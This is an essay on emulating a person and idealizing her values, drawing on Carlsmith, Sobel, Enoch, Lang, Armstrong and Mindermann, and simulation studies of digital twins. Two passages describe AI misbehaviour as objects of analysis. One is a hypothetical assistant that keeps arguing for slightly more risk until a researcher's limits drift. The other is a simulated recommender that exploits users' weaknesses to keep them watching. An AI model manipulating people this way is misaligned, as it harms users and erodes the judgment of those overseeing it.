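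The effect of **longer reasoning** depends on whether the model uses it to work out the correct answer or what the person would say. Kinzinger and Hartmann found that thinking before answering improved their models' ordering of people but not their accuracy. In the reflection tests, thinking made two models answer more like humans. With thinking turned off, Claude Sonnet 5's rate of tempting answers fell from 17.3% to 2.3%, and DeepSeek V4-Pro's from 12.7% to 1.1%. Perhaps these models need time to work out which mistake the character would make, though the researchers did not test this.

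A model that thinks for an hour in someone's name has not necessarily simulated an hour of her thinking. Given another hour, she would start from what she knows and follow her hunches, including some bad ones, while the model can recall a theorem she never learned. Its answer might be better than anything she could produce in a month, which would be useful to a team that only wants the proof checked. But if the team trusts the copy because it trusts her, that trust doesn't extend to the parts of the answer that came from elsewhere.

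A different kind of correction does move a twin toward its original. In *SYN-DIGITS*, Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that even inaccurate twins can capture how answers to different questions are related. In one test, they built twins of 500 people from their film ratings and had the twins rate other films. The twins' ratings correlated with the real ones at 0.349, which rose to 0.406 when the prompt included more of each person's ratings. They then used the twins to learn how ratings of one film relate to ratings of the others, and applied that relationship to each person's real ratings. This raised the correlation to 0.516.

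The improvement comes from relying more on what the person actually did, so it makes the copy more like she was on whichever days were recorded. To copy her best days with the same method, designers would need a record of which days those were.

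## Whether there is one idealized self, and whether it is still the person

An idealized self depends on the procedure that defines it. This isn't a problem if all reasonable procedures lead to much the same person, or if one is clearly right. Joe Carlsmith doubts both in *On the limits of idealized values*. He is a sympathetic critic, since his own best guess had been something like the view that a person's idealized attitudes determine what is valuable for her.

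### No separate store of values

Carlsmith's argument starts with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips" in a slot that holds its goal. They can give Clippy more knowledge and intelligence and check that the goal stays the same. But they learn nothing about its goal by asking what it would want after reflection, because they can already read the goal in the slot.

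Carlsmith assumes that people have no separate part that holds their values, though he acknowledges that others may dispute this. A person's values are mixed up with her beliefs and habits of thought, and many of them conflict. Idealization is meant to turn this mixture into coherent values. On this view, her values are whatever the procedure produces, so designers can't require it to leave them unchanged. They also can't test its accuracy, as they could with proofs, because there would be no independent truth about her values.

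Without those two checks, it is hard to tell insight from damage. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists, and an altruist learns that it would do the same to her. She would call that brainwashing now, but after reading the novel she would say it had shown her a better way to live. It is unclear whether a procedure that gives her all relevant information should include reading the novel.

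One possible test is whether the persuasion would have worked with any content. An orator who could convince her of anything fails this test, but the novel passes because its effect depends on what is in it. The test also casts doubt on some attachments that most people consider healthy. For example, people love their hometown largely because they grew up there, and they would have loved a different one in the same way.

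Full information would also change the person enormously. No human brain could hold it, so Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines. He says this is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious, and that he can't explain its appeal to the present Joe. The present Joe could create either that world or a world of happy puppies, whose appeal he understands, but galaxy Joe warns him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake.

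The present Joe would agree with galaxy Joe if he went through the same process. But the altruist would also agree with the novel if she read it, so neither of them can tell whether to trust the process from the fact that they would agree afterward. Carlsmith adds that someone could start from an ant and build a mind as large as galaxy Joe's, and it would be strange to give that mind much authority over what the ant truly values.

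### Three ways to choose the procedure

Designers could specify the procedure without referring to the person's attitudes, rely on the attitudes she has now, or rely on those she would have after reflection. Carlsmith finds problems with all three.

Full information is the best candidate for a procedure that ignores her attitudes, because someone who has it has no facts left to learn. But facts alone don't settle conflicts between the things she cares about. One of Carlsmith's examples is Francene, who prefers vacationing in New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. She pays for each swap, so she can lose money indefinitely. He supposes that on reflection she would put New York first and Los Angeles last. But giving up any one of the three preferences would make the other two consistent.

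| Preference she gives up | Her order afterwards |
|---|---|
| Los Angeles over New York | New York, San Francisco, Los Angeles |
| New York over San Francisco | San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York |
| San Francisco over Los Angeles | Los Angeles, New York, San Francisco |

Suppose Francene reviews her preferences one at a time and keeps each one that fits those she has already confirmed. She will then give up whichever preference she reviews last. Three versions of her, all equally well informed and equally consistent, could want to visit three different cities just because they reviewed their preferences in different orders. A longer reflection involves many more such choices, including how much weight to give simple principles when they clash with strong intuitions, and whether to decide in a calm mood or an emotional one.

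Designers could instead ask the proof reviewer which way of reflecting she trusts, and follow her answer. But she may be as torn about how to reflect as she is about what to value, and her answer may depend on something as trivial as the weather. Following it also lets her views about reflection override everything else she cares about. In another of Carlsmith's examples, Harriet wants a coworker to suffer and wishes she didn't want this. Most people would side with the wish, but both are her desires, and someone has to explain why a desire about desires should take priority. The proof reviewer could also choose a bad procedure. If it led her to give up something she cherishes, she might reasonably conclude that the procedure was at fault.

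The remaining option is to use the procedure she would choose after reflection, but this is circular until someone specifies how she would reflect. Designers could accept any procedure that the resulting person would endorse, but Carlsmith concludes that this test is too easy to pass. If someone brainwashed her into caring only about paperclips, she would probably be grateful, because she would think the brainwashing had taught her how much paperclips matter. Having copies of her check every step doesn't settle the matter either, since it is hard to say why ten copies should review it for a thousand years rather than a hundred copies for a billion.

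### Whether one mind could compare every life

Philosophers had already asked whether a fully informed self is even possible. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argues that accounts of well-being based on such a self are unworkable. To judge which of two lives would be better for someone, her idealized self has to know what each is like from the inside. A written report may not be enough, because some things can be learned only through experience. She may therefore have to live each life, and there are two ways she could do it.

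If she lived the lives one after another and remembered them all, her memories would change the later lives. For example, part of what an Amish farmer's life is like may come from never having known any other, and someone who remembers twenty years as a banker can't experience that. If she instead forgot each life before starting the next and recovered all the memories at the end, she would have many verdicts from different points of view, with no obvious way to combine them into one.

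Sobel also points out that idealization removes limits that help shape how people value things. Murphy (1999) compares this objection with a familiar complaint about Rawls, that the people who choose principles of justice in his thought experiment are too abstract to choose anything. A self who had lived every possible life might find the actual person's life so limited that she would wish that person dead.

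In *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) discusses the common idea that we could judge our options well if we had enough information about all of them at once. She argues that such full information is incoherent, and that a fully informed self might lack authority over the actual person. According to Norlin's (1995) review, she holds that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes a similar intuition, that the ends by which we judge someone's life must not be completely alien to her own ends. Galaxy Joe's light patterns seem to fail this condition.

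Rosati objects in part that full-information accounts identify a person with her present motives, even though people also ask what kind of person to be and may have ideals that conflict with those motives. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals can count among her motives. If so, an idealized self could take her ideals into account, but it would still have to decide how much weight to give them against everything else she wants.

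Other defenders reply that the critics demand too much precision. People compare ice cream flavors well enough without tasting them all at once, and a much larger mind might combine points of view that we can't. Murphy suggests that a theory requiring less information might avoid the objections altogether. But any limit on information raises the question of where to set it. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, objects that a limit set by the science of the person's own day, like the one Brandt used, would make her good depend implausibly on when she lived. This problem matters less to designers than to philosophers, because designers want a copy that gives better advice and don't need to define the good. They can tell the reviewer more about her options without giving her the experience of every possible life.

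### Why idealize at all

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asks why people who deny that there is an independent truth about value should want idealization. We keep a watch's battery charged because we want the watch to track the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a weak battery couldn't make the watch wrong. Similarly, if a person's reactions track an independent truth about what is good, there is a good reason to remove her tiredness and ignorance. But if her reactions are what make things good, it is unclear why the tired ones should count for less.

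Enoch's challenge gives some unexpected support to copying a person's ordinary days when the question is about values. If there is no truth about acceptable risk apart from her attitudes, designers need a reason to ignore the attitudes she has when she is tired. Saying that she judges better when rested assumes that there is a right answer for her to reach.

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that people who think value depends on attitudes have their own reason to idealize. He describes a woman who wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. She wants the marriage she imagines, not the one she would get. Informing her makes her attitude apply to the real option, which is a reason to do so even if there is no independent truth about what is good for her. Enoch, in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, maintains that the challenge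 stands.

Sobel's reply seems to be a strong defense of correcting a person's false beliefs about her options. It is a much weaker defense of making her calmer, more empathetic or more consistent, because she could understand her options perfectly and still be angry or torn. These changes need the most defense, and Carlsmith suspects that idealization is appealing partly because of simple cases of factual error.

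### Convergence, tolerance and small steps

The procedures might still converge. Over several centuries, the order in which someone reads books may stop mattering, as long as she reads them all. Carlsmith accepts that convergence is possible, but nobody has shown that it would happen.

Even if a person's possible idealized selves don't converge, their partial agreement may be enough to be useful, just as the word "bald" is useful although nobody can say exactly how many hairs a bald man may have. Carlsmith's possible selves might disagree about many things, but hardly any of them would want to eat as many bricks as possible or torture cats, so doing either would be a mistake for him by the standards of almost all of them. This reply works best for questions on which nearly all versions of a person agree, and many of those can be answered without an idealized self.

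A commenter on Carlsmith's essay gave a more practical reply. The commenter agrees that idealization doesn't work as a definition of what is good, but considers it a useful heuristic when people are too busy avoiding catastrophe to think carefully. He suggests taking "little baby steps each of which ratifies the next". A person approves a version of herself in a slightly better position to think, that version approves another, and so on. The first few steps might only give her more sleep or remove an urgent danger. The commenter was probably Christiano, since Carlsmith's answer mentions the commenter's own 2012 post, which sketched such a process in detail.

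This is much better than accepting any procedure that the resulting self endorses, because the person has to approve it beforehand. The altruist can refuse the novel today, and nobody can brainwash her and then cite her later gratitude as consent.

But small steps don't prevent drift. Suppose a researcher would release an AI model only if its chance of causing serious harm were below 1%. She approves any successor whose limit is within 5% of her own in relative terms, and her successors follow the same rule. If every step raises the limit by the full 5%, then after 50 steps it is

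1% × 1.05⁵⁰ ≈ 11.5%

The original might be appalled by the last version, even though each version approved the next. Steps of 1% would only delay this, reaching the same limit after about 245 steps. If each step were instead equally likely to raise or lower the limit by 5%, there would be about a two-in-three chance that the limit was still between 0.7% and 1.4% after 50 steps. So a steady push in one direction, for example from an AI assistant that always argues for slightly more risk, is a greater danger than random changes.

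Christiano later proposed multiplying together the shares of value that people think they have kept. This method might not detect this drift, because a researcher who approves of her new limit may report that she has lost nothing, and the product would stay at 1.

Small steps don't remove the effect of order either. Francene could approve each review of her preferences, and where she ended up would still depend on the order of the reviews. The commenter concedes much of this. He expects the method to lose most of its value after a few steps fix the most obvious problems, and he notes that even early steps can change the balance between a person's conflicting desires, much as early reforms in a group can change who holds power.

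Designers could add a rule that no version may differ too much from the original. If they capped the total change in the researcher's limit at 20%, the upward drift would have to stop after three full steps. But the cap would also block a larger change she had good reasons to make. They could ask the original to approve exceptions, but she can't judge a version whose reasons she doesn't understand.

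### Lang's two models of the user

A similar choice arises for AI advisers that help people live by their own values. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025) describes an adviser that could "drop anchor" and preserve the values its user started with, or "chase the horizon" and adjust to what she now values or who she hopes to become. Lang calls the difficulty of choosing between these the Anchoring Problem.

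Lang's adviser would hold one model of the user as she is and another of her aspirational self, and would give the advice most likely to narrow the gap between them. Suppose a generous host offers the user a meat dish, and she asks the adviser whether to eat it. The model of her aspirational self is a vegetarian, so the adviser suggests that she decline. She replies that this isn't who she is or wants to be. Lang gives three possible explanations:

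- **A bad model.** The adviser has misunderstood her or her aspirations.
- **A real change.** The models were accurate, but she has since come to value something else.
- **Weakness or self-ignorance.** The models are accurate, but she denies it, perhaps because the meat is tempting.

If she says she has never cared about being a vegetarian, the model is probably wrong, and if she says she no longer cares, she has probably changed. But someone making excuses can say either. Lang concedes that in the hardest cases it seems almost hopeless to tell from conversation whether someone is making an excuse or has really changed.

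Lang draws on the philosopher Agnes Callard's account of inner conflict. A visitor with one day in a town may have to choose between a hike and a concert, but she can value both without contradiction. A struggling vegetarian is more deeply divided, because from the point of view she endorses, the taste of meat is no reason to eat it. Lang would have the adviser support the endorsed point of view by default. It shouldn't always do so, because a better value may first appear as a temptation, as it does for Huckleberry Finn when he helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is doing wrong.

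Lang's remedy is co-reasoning, in which the adviser and the user give each other reasons before the adviser revises its models. The adviser might ask the user what she felt when it made the suggestion, or whether she has previously met demands that seemed too great. An abrupt, major change with little explanation needs more support than a minor one. If the evidence is inconclusive, the adviser leaves its models unchanged and waits to learn more.

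These rules would protect a user from a sudden conversion, but less well from gradual drift. Each 5% change in the researcher's limit is minor, so it would need little justification. The adviser could catch the drift only by comparing her current limit with the one she had years earlier. Lang does want the adviser to compare her behavior over long periods and raise discrepancies with her, which would help.

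An adviser can also create the self it claims to describe. People often give machines too much authority, and a user told that she is cautious at heart may start to behave cautiously. Lang suggests that the adviser use the least manipulative forms of influence unless the user chooses otherwise. His paper is theoretical and gives no experimental evidence that co-reasoning would work.

Even this highly personalized adviser needs a theory of how values change, and Lang concludes that the user can't supply it. Suppose the adviser used her theory and she then changed her mind about it. The adviser would have to use the old theory to decide whether to accept the new one, and accepting the new one would undermine the adviser's reason for accepting it. The builders therefore have to choose the theory, and Carlsmith thinks facts alone can't settle that kind of choice.

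Co-reasoning also depends on the person being able to follow her copy's reasoning. A team could show today's researcher what her copy concluded after a simulated month and ask for her objections. After several simulated centuries, the copy might be unable to explain itself to her, just as galaxy Joe could not explain himself to the present Joe.

### How observers decide which self is real

Builders who have to choose a procedure may rely on their sense of who the person really is, but experiments suggest that this sense depends partly on the observer's own values. In *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014), the psychologists George Newman and Paul Bloom and the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked participants whether behavior they read about reflected a person's true self. Participants were more likely to say yes when they considered the behavior morally good, whether it came from a belief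 or a feeling. People with different politics could therefore disagree about which version of the same person was the real one.

Strohminger, Knobe and Newman reviewed research of this kind in *The True Self* (2017) and concluded that the true self, as people ordinarily think of it, is not something scientists could discover inside a person, partly because it depends so much on who is judging. In *The Essential Moral Self* (2014), Strohminger and Nichols found that when people judge whether someone is still the same person, they give more weight to changes in moral traits than to changes in other mental features, including memory.

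These experiments suggest that a builder's feeling of recognition is poor evidence that a copy is still the same person. They don't prove that every version of a person is equally authentic, because they are about how people judge others. If a copy of the researcher comes to accept more risk, a team that wants to release its model may think she has matured, while a more cautious team looking at the same copy may think the procedure has corrupted her.

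A team can limit this bias by writing down the procedure before running it, including the reading list, the length of the reflection and the grounds for rejecting a result. Otherwise, the team can keep adjusting the procedure until the copy agrees with them. The researcher should have a say in choosing the procedure, since the team will present the result as her view. Carlsmith's objections show that she can be wrong about procedures too, however.

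The team could also run the reflection several times, varying arbitrary details such as the order of the books. If all three versions of Francene would rather visit any of the cities than stay at home, she can act on that, but she shouldn't put much weight on any one version's favorite city. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence when every copy uses the same language model, because the agreement may come from the model rather than the researcher.

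Carlsmith would treat idealized selves as advisers and keep the decision for himself. He finds it easiest to trust a ghost of himself that has endless patience and can go anywhere in space and time, but isn't much smarter than he is. He would trust it less as it made copies, changed itself and built a civilization he couldn't understand. This seems a sensible guide for builders too, because a copy that has had an extra month to reflect can still explain its reasons to the researcher, and she can say whether she could see herself holding them.

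Carlsmith thinks that people could refuse to follow an idealized self even if every procedure led to the same one. A friend of his was distressed that his idealized self might be like Voldemort, and Carlsmith replies that the friend could reject that self. A team can reject its copy's values in the same way only if the copy gives advice and doesn't already control what it advises on.

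## How each version can be checked against what the person did

Designers can test a copy of someone by keeping part of her record out of its training and then checking its predictions against that part. This works for her ordinary days, and for her best days if the designers know which days those were. There is no record of her idealized self, so evidence about it has to be indirect.

### Scoring three copies of the proof reviewer

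Suppose a team has built three copies of the proof reviewer. One forecasts that she will catch a flaw 65.5% of the time, which is her typical-day rate. Another forecasts 90%, her best-day rate. The last forecasts 99%, an assumed figure for what she would do with a free month for each proof. The team scores them by log loss, which is the log score from the likelihood argument with its sign reversed, so lower is better. On her ordinary record, a forecast of p has a loss of

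L(p) = −0.655 · ln p − 0.345 · ln(1 − p)

On her best-day record the weights are 0.90 and 0.10 instead.

| Forecast | Loss on her ordinary days | Loss on her best days | Loss after a free month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.655 | 0.64 | 0.49 | No record |
| 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.33 | No record |
| 0.99 | 1.60 | 0.47 | No record |

When the copies are scored against what she did on ordinary days, those that portray a better reviewer score worse. The 99% copy would come last even if it were exactly right about what she would do with a month, because it gave her only a 1% chance of missing. Dividing the scores by how consistently she repeats her own answers wouldn't change the order.

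The 90% copy scores best on her best days, as it should. But the team has to identify those days by her state, as it would when choosing what to copy. If it tests the copies only on reviews in which she caught the flaw, the 99% copy has a loss of 0.01 and the 90% copy a loss of 0.11, so the most flattering copy scores best whatever her real catch rate is.

Best days are also scarce. If the team holds out 40 of her 200 reviews, only about six will come from best days. A reviewer who catches 90% of flaws has a 53% chance of catching all six, and one who catches 99% has a 94% chance, so a perfect score is weak evidence for telling them apart. The team should hold out whole days, because her state on a given day affects all the reviews she writes that day, and preferably recent days, because she changes over time.

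Matching her average is also a weak test. Suppose again that she catches 91% of familiar flaws and 40% of unfamiliar ones, in equal numbers. A copy that predicts 65.5% for every proof matches her average but has a loss of 0.64 on her ordinary days, compared with 0.49 for a copy that predicts the two rates separately. Scoring each proof separately lets a team tell whether a copy predicts which flaws she misses.

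### Four explanations of the same choices

More data would make the checks on her ordinary and best days more precise, but even a complete record would not be enough to check her idealized values. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides a person into two parts. Her reward function R is how much she values each action in each situation. Her planner p turns those values into choices and contains all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only her policy π, which is what she does in every situation, and any pair of p and R that satisfies p(R) = π fits it.

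Any set of values (a reward function) is compatible with any pattern of behavior (a policy), because for every pattern of behavior there is a planner that produces it whatever values it is given.

Suppose an emulation is meant to copy a researcher who decides whether to release slightly risky AI models. She always rejects release when rested and always approves it when tired. With two states and two options, she could have any of four preferences, and each fits her decisions.

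| What she values | How she plans | What she would do without planning flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Well when rested, badly when tired | Always reject |
| Speed | Badly when rested, well when tired | Always approve |
| Safety when rested, speed when tired | Always well | Reject when rested, approve when tired |
| Speed when rested, safety when tired | Always badly | Approve when rested, reject when tired |

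All four explanations predict the same choices, so they would get the same log loss on a record of any length. A copy of her ordinary days could use any of them. But an idealization procedure that removes her mistakes would produce a different person depending on which explanation it used.

Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it fails here. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that describes something. Any pair that fits can generate her behavior, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behavior. And some absurd pairs are barely longer than that minimum:

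- She values nothing, and her planner simply produces her behavior.
- She values doing exactly what she does, and plans perfectly.
- She hates doing exactly what she does, and always picks the worst option.

A believable account of a real person has to be long, because it must describe her biases in detail. One such bias is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, changes what people will pay for something. A full account would need to include how strongly anchoring affects her and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Reversing the sign of both her values and the planner that turns them into actions leaves the predicted behavior unchanged and adds almost nothing to the account's length, so we can't use simplicity to tell what she wants from its exact opposite.

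This part of the argument is less secure than the theorem. It depends on which programming languages count as reasonable, and the claim that believable accounts are more complex is a conjecture with qualitative support. But anyone relying on simplicity would still have to explain why it should favor the believable account, and there is no agreed way to do that.

The designers need normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what she values or how she reasons that they can't learn from her behavior. In the small case, two are enough. If they assume that she values the same thing whether rested or tired, only safety and speed remain as possible values. If they also assume that she plans well when rested, only safety remains. Someone who thinks tiredness removes her anxiety could instead assume that she plans well when tired, and conclude from the same record that she values speed. So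 a team that copies her best days to learn her values has already made such an assumption.

*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) expresses the problem as H(R, p) > H(π), where H measures uncertainty, R is what the person values, p is how she turns those values into actions, and π is her behavior. If the four explanations are equally likely once the team knows her behavior, the team lacks two bits of information, and each of the two assumptions supplies one. Some assumptions seem too obvious to write down, such as that a red-faced person shouting insults is probably angry. Others are small idealization procedures, such as "remove any unconscious prejudices and fears within me". Gorman and Armstrong think a complete list would be far too complex to write by hand.

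They also simulated video recommenders, and the results followed the same pattern as the reviewer's scores. A recommender given its users' preferences and weaknesses got them to finish about 77% of its videos, but left them worse off than if they had done something else. One that recommended the videos they would most prefer made them better off, although they finished only 46%. Someone who judged the recommenders by what users did would have picked the harmful one. Gorman and Armstrong could measure the harm only because they had invented the users and written down their preferences.

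Asking the researcher what she values doesn't get around the theorem, since her answer is one more piece of behavior. To use it, designers have to assume that she is honest and knows herself. Examining how her brain produces her choices might help more. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls Bob's bet at poker with a hand that only four tens can beat. She may want his money and think his hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. She makes the same choice either way, but by a different algorithm. Reading the algorithm shows which motive she had only if someone knows that the part labeled "cards" really represents cards, and the parts of a human brain aren't labeled at all.

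Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning try to infer people's values from their behavior, usually by assuming a model of how people make mistakes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how much ambiguity about a person's values remains under the most common models, and how far her behavior can depart from each model before the model leads to false conclusions. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider a person who is still learning to act well, as a researcher often is. They prove that an observer can learn her preferences in some settings if her mistakes shrink in a specified way, and that no such guarantee is possible in others.

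An assumption can support more conclusions when the data are richer. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses the time people take to choose and models them as accumulating evidence until they reach a threshold. Under that model, choices and response times together reveal a group's average preference, which choices alone can't. But the proof assumes everyone has the same threshold, while caution may vary between people and over time, as the paper notes. A tired reviewer may well settle for less evidence, so the assumption could fail in just the cases where a copier needs it.

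*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that assuming a framework for someone's values and then estimating the details from data hides a normative commitment in a modeling choice. This is true, but the estimate can still be useful. People often agree when they judge one another's motives, and Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions. A team can state its assumptions and show how the copy would change under different ones, but it can't claim that the result came from the person's record alone.

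### Predicting slow judgments from quick ones

Matters of fact seem more promising, because a person can give a quick answer and then a slower one, and researchers can check their predictions of the slower answer against the one she gives. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the research organization Ought tried this on a large scale in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018).

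Their interest was partly in AI safety. They thought that imitating people's decisions was promising only if the system imitated careful ones, and that a system making thousands of such judgments per second could be more capable than any person yet still understandable to people. But careful judgments take a long time to collect. Ought's project page, *Predicting Slow Judgments*, gives the example of a judgment that takes five hours of research and yields one item of training data. They hoped that many quick judgments could make up for having few slow ones.

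The group collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people on two tasks. In the Fermi task, people estimated the probability that one quantity was smaller than another, for example that a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. They could not look anything up. They had 15 seconds for a fast answer, another 60 seconds to revise it into a medium one, and another 180 seconds for a slow one. In the Politifact task, they estimated the probability that a statement by an American politician or journalist was true. Professional fact-checkers had already rated the statements. People could search the web, and the three periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds.

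Evans and colleagues then trained several methods to predict each person's slow answers. In one version, they used all the slow judgments in the training data. In two harder versions, they hid most of them, leaving slow judgments for about 10% and 3% of person-question pairs. The table gives the mean squared error, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the person's own.

| Prediction method | Politifact: all | 10% | 3% | Fermi: all | 10% | 3% |
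|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers of similar people (nearest neighbors) | 0.127 | 0.130 | 0.133 | 0.115 | 0.125 | 0.134 |
| Patterns across people and questions (singular value decomposition) | 0.124 | 0.126 | 0.127 | 0.102 | 0.113 | 0.112 |
| Neural network, steady change over time | 0.131 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.137 | 0.141 | 0.141 |
| Neural network, any change over time | 0.130 | 0.131 | 0.129 | 0.136 | 0.136 | 0.138 |
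| Bayesian regression on everyone's answers to the question | 0.123 | 0.126 | 0.127 | 0.098 | 0.107 | 0.114 |
| True answer with full confidence | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.216 |
| True answer with people's average confidence | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Always 50% | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.138 |

Predicting that people would be fully confident in the correct answer did much worse than always predicting 50%. If someone ends up 70% sure of a true statement, a prediction of 100% has a squared error of 0.09, while a prediction of 50% has an error of 0.04. Full confidence does better only when the person ends up more than 75% sure of the right answer. People were often still unsure or wrong after several minutes of thought, so a machine that gives the right answer is a bad copy of someone's slow judgment. Knowing the correct answers did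 help once the predictions accounted for how confident people usually were.

The regression was the best of the ordinary methods in most columns. With all the data, its error was 10% lower than that of constant guessing on Politifact and 29% lower on Fermi. But it used only how other people had answered the same question at different speeds, with no information about the person answering or the text of the question. So its success is no evidence that anyone can predict how a particular person's view will develop.

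Evans and colleagues concluded that their data were unlikely to make a good test, for several reasons. Slow answers were more accurate than fast ones, but by less than they had expected. Differences between people were hard to tell from noise, and the best two-thirds of participants may not have differed in skill. Half of the participants in each task answered five questions or fewer. With fewer than 2,500 questions per task, the methods of the time couldn't learn to predict from a question's wording how hard people would find it.

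They suggested using tasks that need more research and in which each extra bit of work improves the answer, collecting more answers from each person, and asking for more than a single probability. They had already tried a third task, in which researchers judged how useful machine-learning papers were for their own work, but too few volunteers took part. In slides on the project, *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments* (2018), they also proposed recording the steps of people's thinking, such as their web searches.

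A current language model would correctly answer many of the questions that the 2018 methods could not. It would still have to predict how unsure a given person would remain, and digital twins, which tend to show more knowledge than the people they copy, do badly at that.

### Predicting opinions after a real deliberation

Deliberative polls give people more than six minutes to think. The political scientist James Fishkin developed them to find out what a representative group of the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue more deeply (*DeliberationBench*, 2026). Organizers poll the participants, let them study and discuss the issue, and poll them again.

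In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tested six language models against South Korea's 2017 poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. For each model, they created 498 agents and gave each one the age, sex, province, occupation and party from a real participant's record in the first survey. The agents read short summaries of both sides' arguments and debated in groups of six for three rounds. The table gives the share who favored resuming construction, among those who took a side.

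| Stage | Real panel | Range across the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Before any information | 57.0% | 28.7% to 89.0% |
| After studying the arguments | 59.3% | 34.0% to 63.3% |
| After discussion | 59.2% | 30.6% to 49.1% |

Five of the six models differed significantly from the real panel before anyone had read anything. By the end, all six produced a majority for halting construction, while the real panel favored resuming it. Every model correctly stated the real outcome when asked directly, and replacing the plant's name with a fictional one hardly changed the results.

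A forecast that nobody would change their mind would have missed the final figure by only 2.2 points, while the closest simulated debate missed it by about 10. Any test of predicted reflection needs a comparison with this no-change forecast, because a copy that repeats a person's present view can look like a good predictor of her future one. When Jang and colleagues told the agents how the people they copied had first answered, the results moved closer to the panel's, mostly because the agents kept to the side they had been given.

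A transcript in which a copy gives reasons and then changes its mind is weak evidence that the reasons changed its mind, even if the debate looks convincing. In a related experiment on other policy questions, between 35% and 50% of agents switched sides, but the groups reached nearly the same overall positions when each agent saw only its own earlier remarks.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, since the real panel met for three days with experts and moderators, while the models had only five facts about each person. It also can't test predictions about individuals, because the organizers did not release individual records from the later surveys. If 59 of 100 people favor a plan, and 20 of them turn against it while 20 opponents come to support it, a forecast that nobody will change gets the total exactly right but is wrong about 40 people. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), an analysis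 of three large deliberative polls, found similar movement, with participants changing places relative to one another instead of all shifting in the same direction.

Some evidence suggests that current twins change their minds in the wrong cases. In one study in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, people with more extreme attitudes changed them less, as psychologists would expect if extreme views are usually firmer, but their twins changed more. For every ten points further from neutral, a person's attitude changed by about 0.4 points less and a twin's by about 0.6 points more. The effects are small, but the twins' pattern looks like a drift toward average opinions, which someone could easily mistake for open-mindedness.

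### More time, and extrapolation

Designers can run a cleaner test for one particular person. They ask the copy what she will conclude after a month on a question, and seal its answer so that it can't influence hers. Then they give her the month and compare the two answers. They should choose at random which questions get a month, since she would probably pick the hardest ones.

This is the most direct evidence available about a version of a person who has thought for longer, but it accumulates slowly. At a month per proof, she can check about twelve a year. If she actually caught 90% of flaws, she would still have a 28% chance of catching all twelve, so a perfect year would not establish that she catches 99%. Testing copies of fifty researchers, with one month-long question each, would be faster. That would show whether the method works for researchers in general, but this is less reassuring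 if the team chose one researcher for her unusual judgment. Once she has spent the month, her conclusion also becomes part of the record of what she did, and what she would think after ten years remains untested.

Designers might extend the trend instead. Suppose she catches 40% of flaws after one day, 60% after two and 70% after three. The daily gain halves from 20 points to 10, which suggests that she will level off at 80%. But the share she misses also fits 120%/(n + 1) exactly, where n is the number of days, and that formula suggests that she would eventually catch almost every flaw.

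| Days | Gains halve each day | Misses shrink as 1/(n + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 70% | 70% |
| 4 | 75% | 76% |
| 30 | 80% | 96% |

A fourth day barely helps to choose between the curves. The team would need about 7,500 reviews to estimate her rate to within about one percentage point. A test at ten days would separate the curves much better (80% against 89%), so measurements far apart are more useful than many close together. Neither curve accounts for the possibility that after three weeks she persuades herself of a clever but wrong reading.

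Extrapolating her opinions is even riskier, because her views on acceptable risk have no limit comparable to the 100% maximum on her success at finding flaws. A steady trend in those views over three months might stop once she has read the main arguments, or reverse when she reads a new one.

### Deliberated judgment

A team could bring the arguments to her instead of waiting for her to think of every one. *A formal framework for deliberated judgment* (Cailloux and Meinard, 2018) describes precisely how this might work. The paper is for decision analysts, who want to give clients recommendations that the clients truly endorse.

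Cailloux and Meinard start with a set of claims and a set of arguments for or against them. One argument *trumps* another if the person thinks it makes the other ineffective. Her opinion about this can change with her mood or with what she has just heard, so they allow for many perspectives she might take. An argument is *decisive* if no other argument trumps it from any of her perspectives. Her deliberated judgment is the set of claims that decisive arguments support. The standard is her own because only her opinion determines what trumps what. Her deliberated judgment can contain both a claim and its opposite, for instance if two forecasts she trusts equally disagree about tomorrow's rain.

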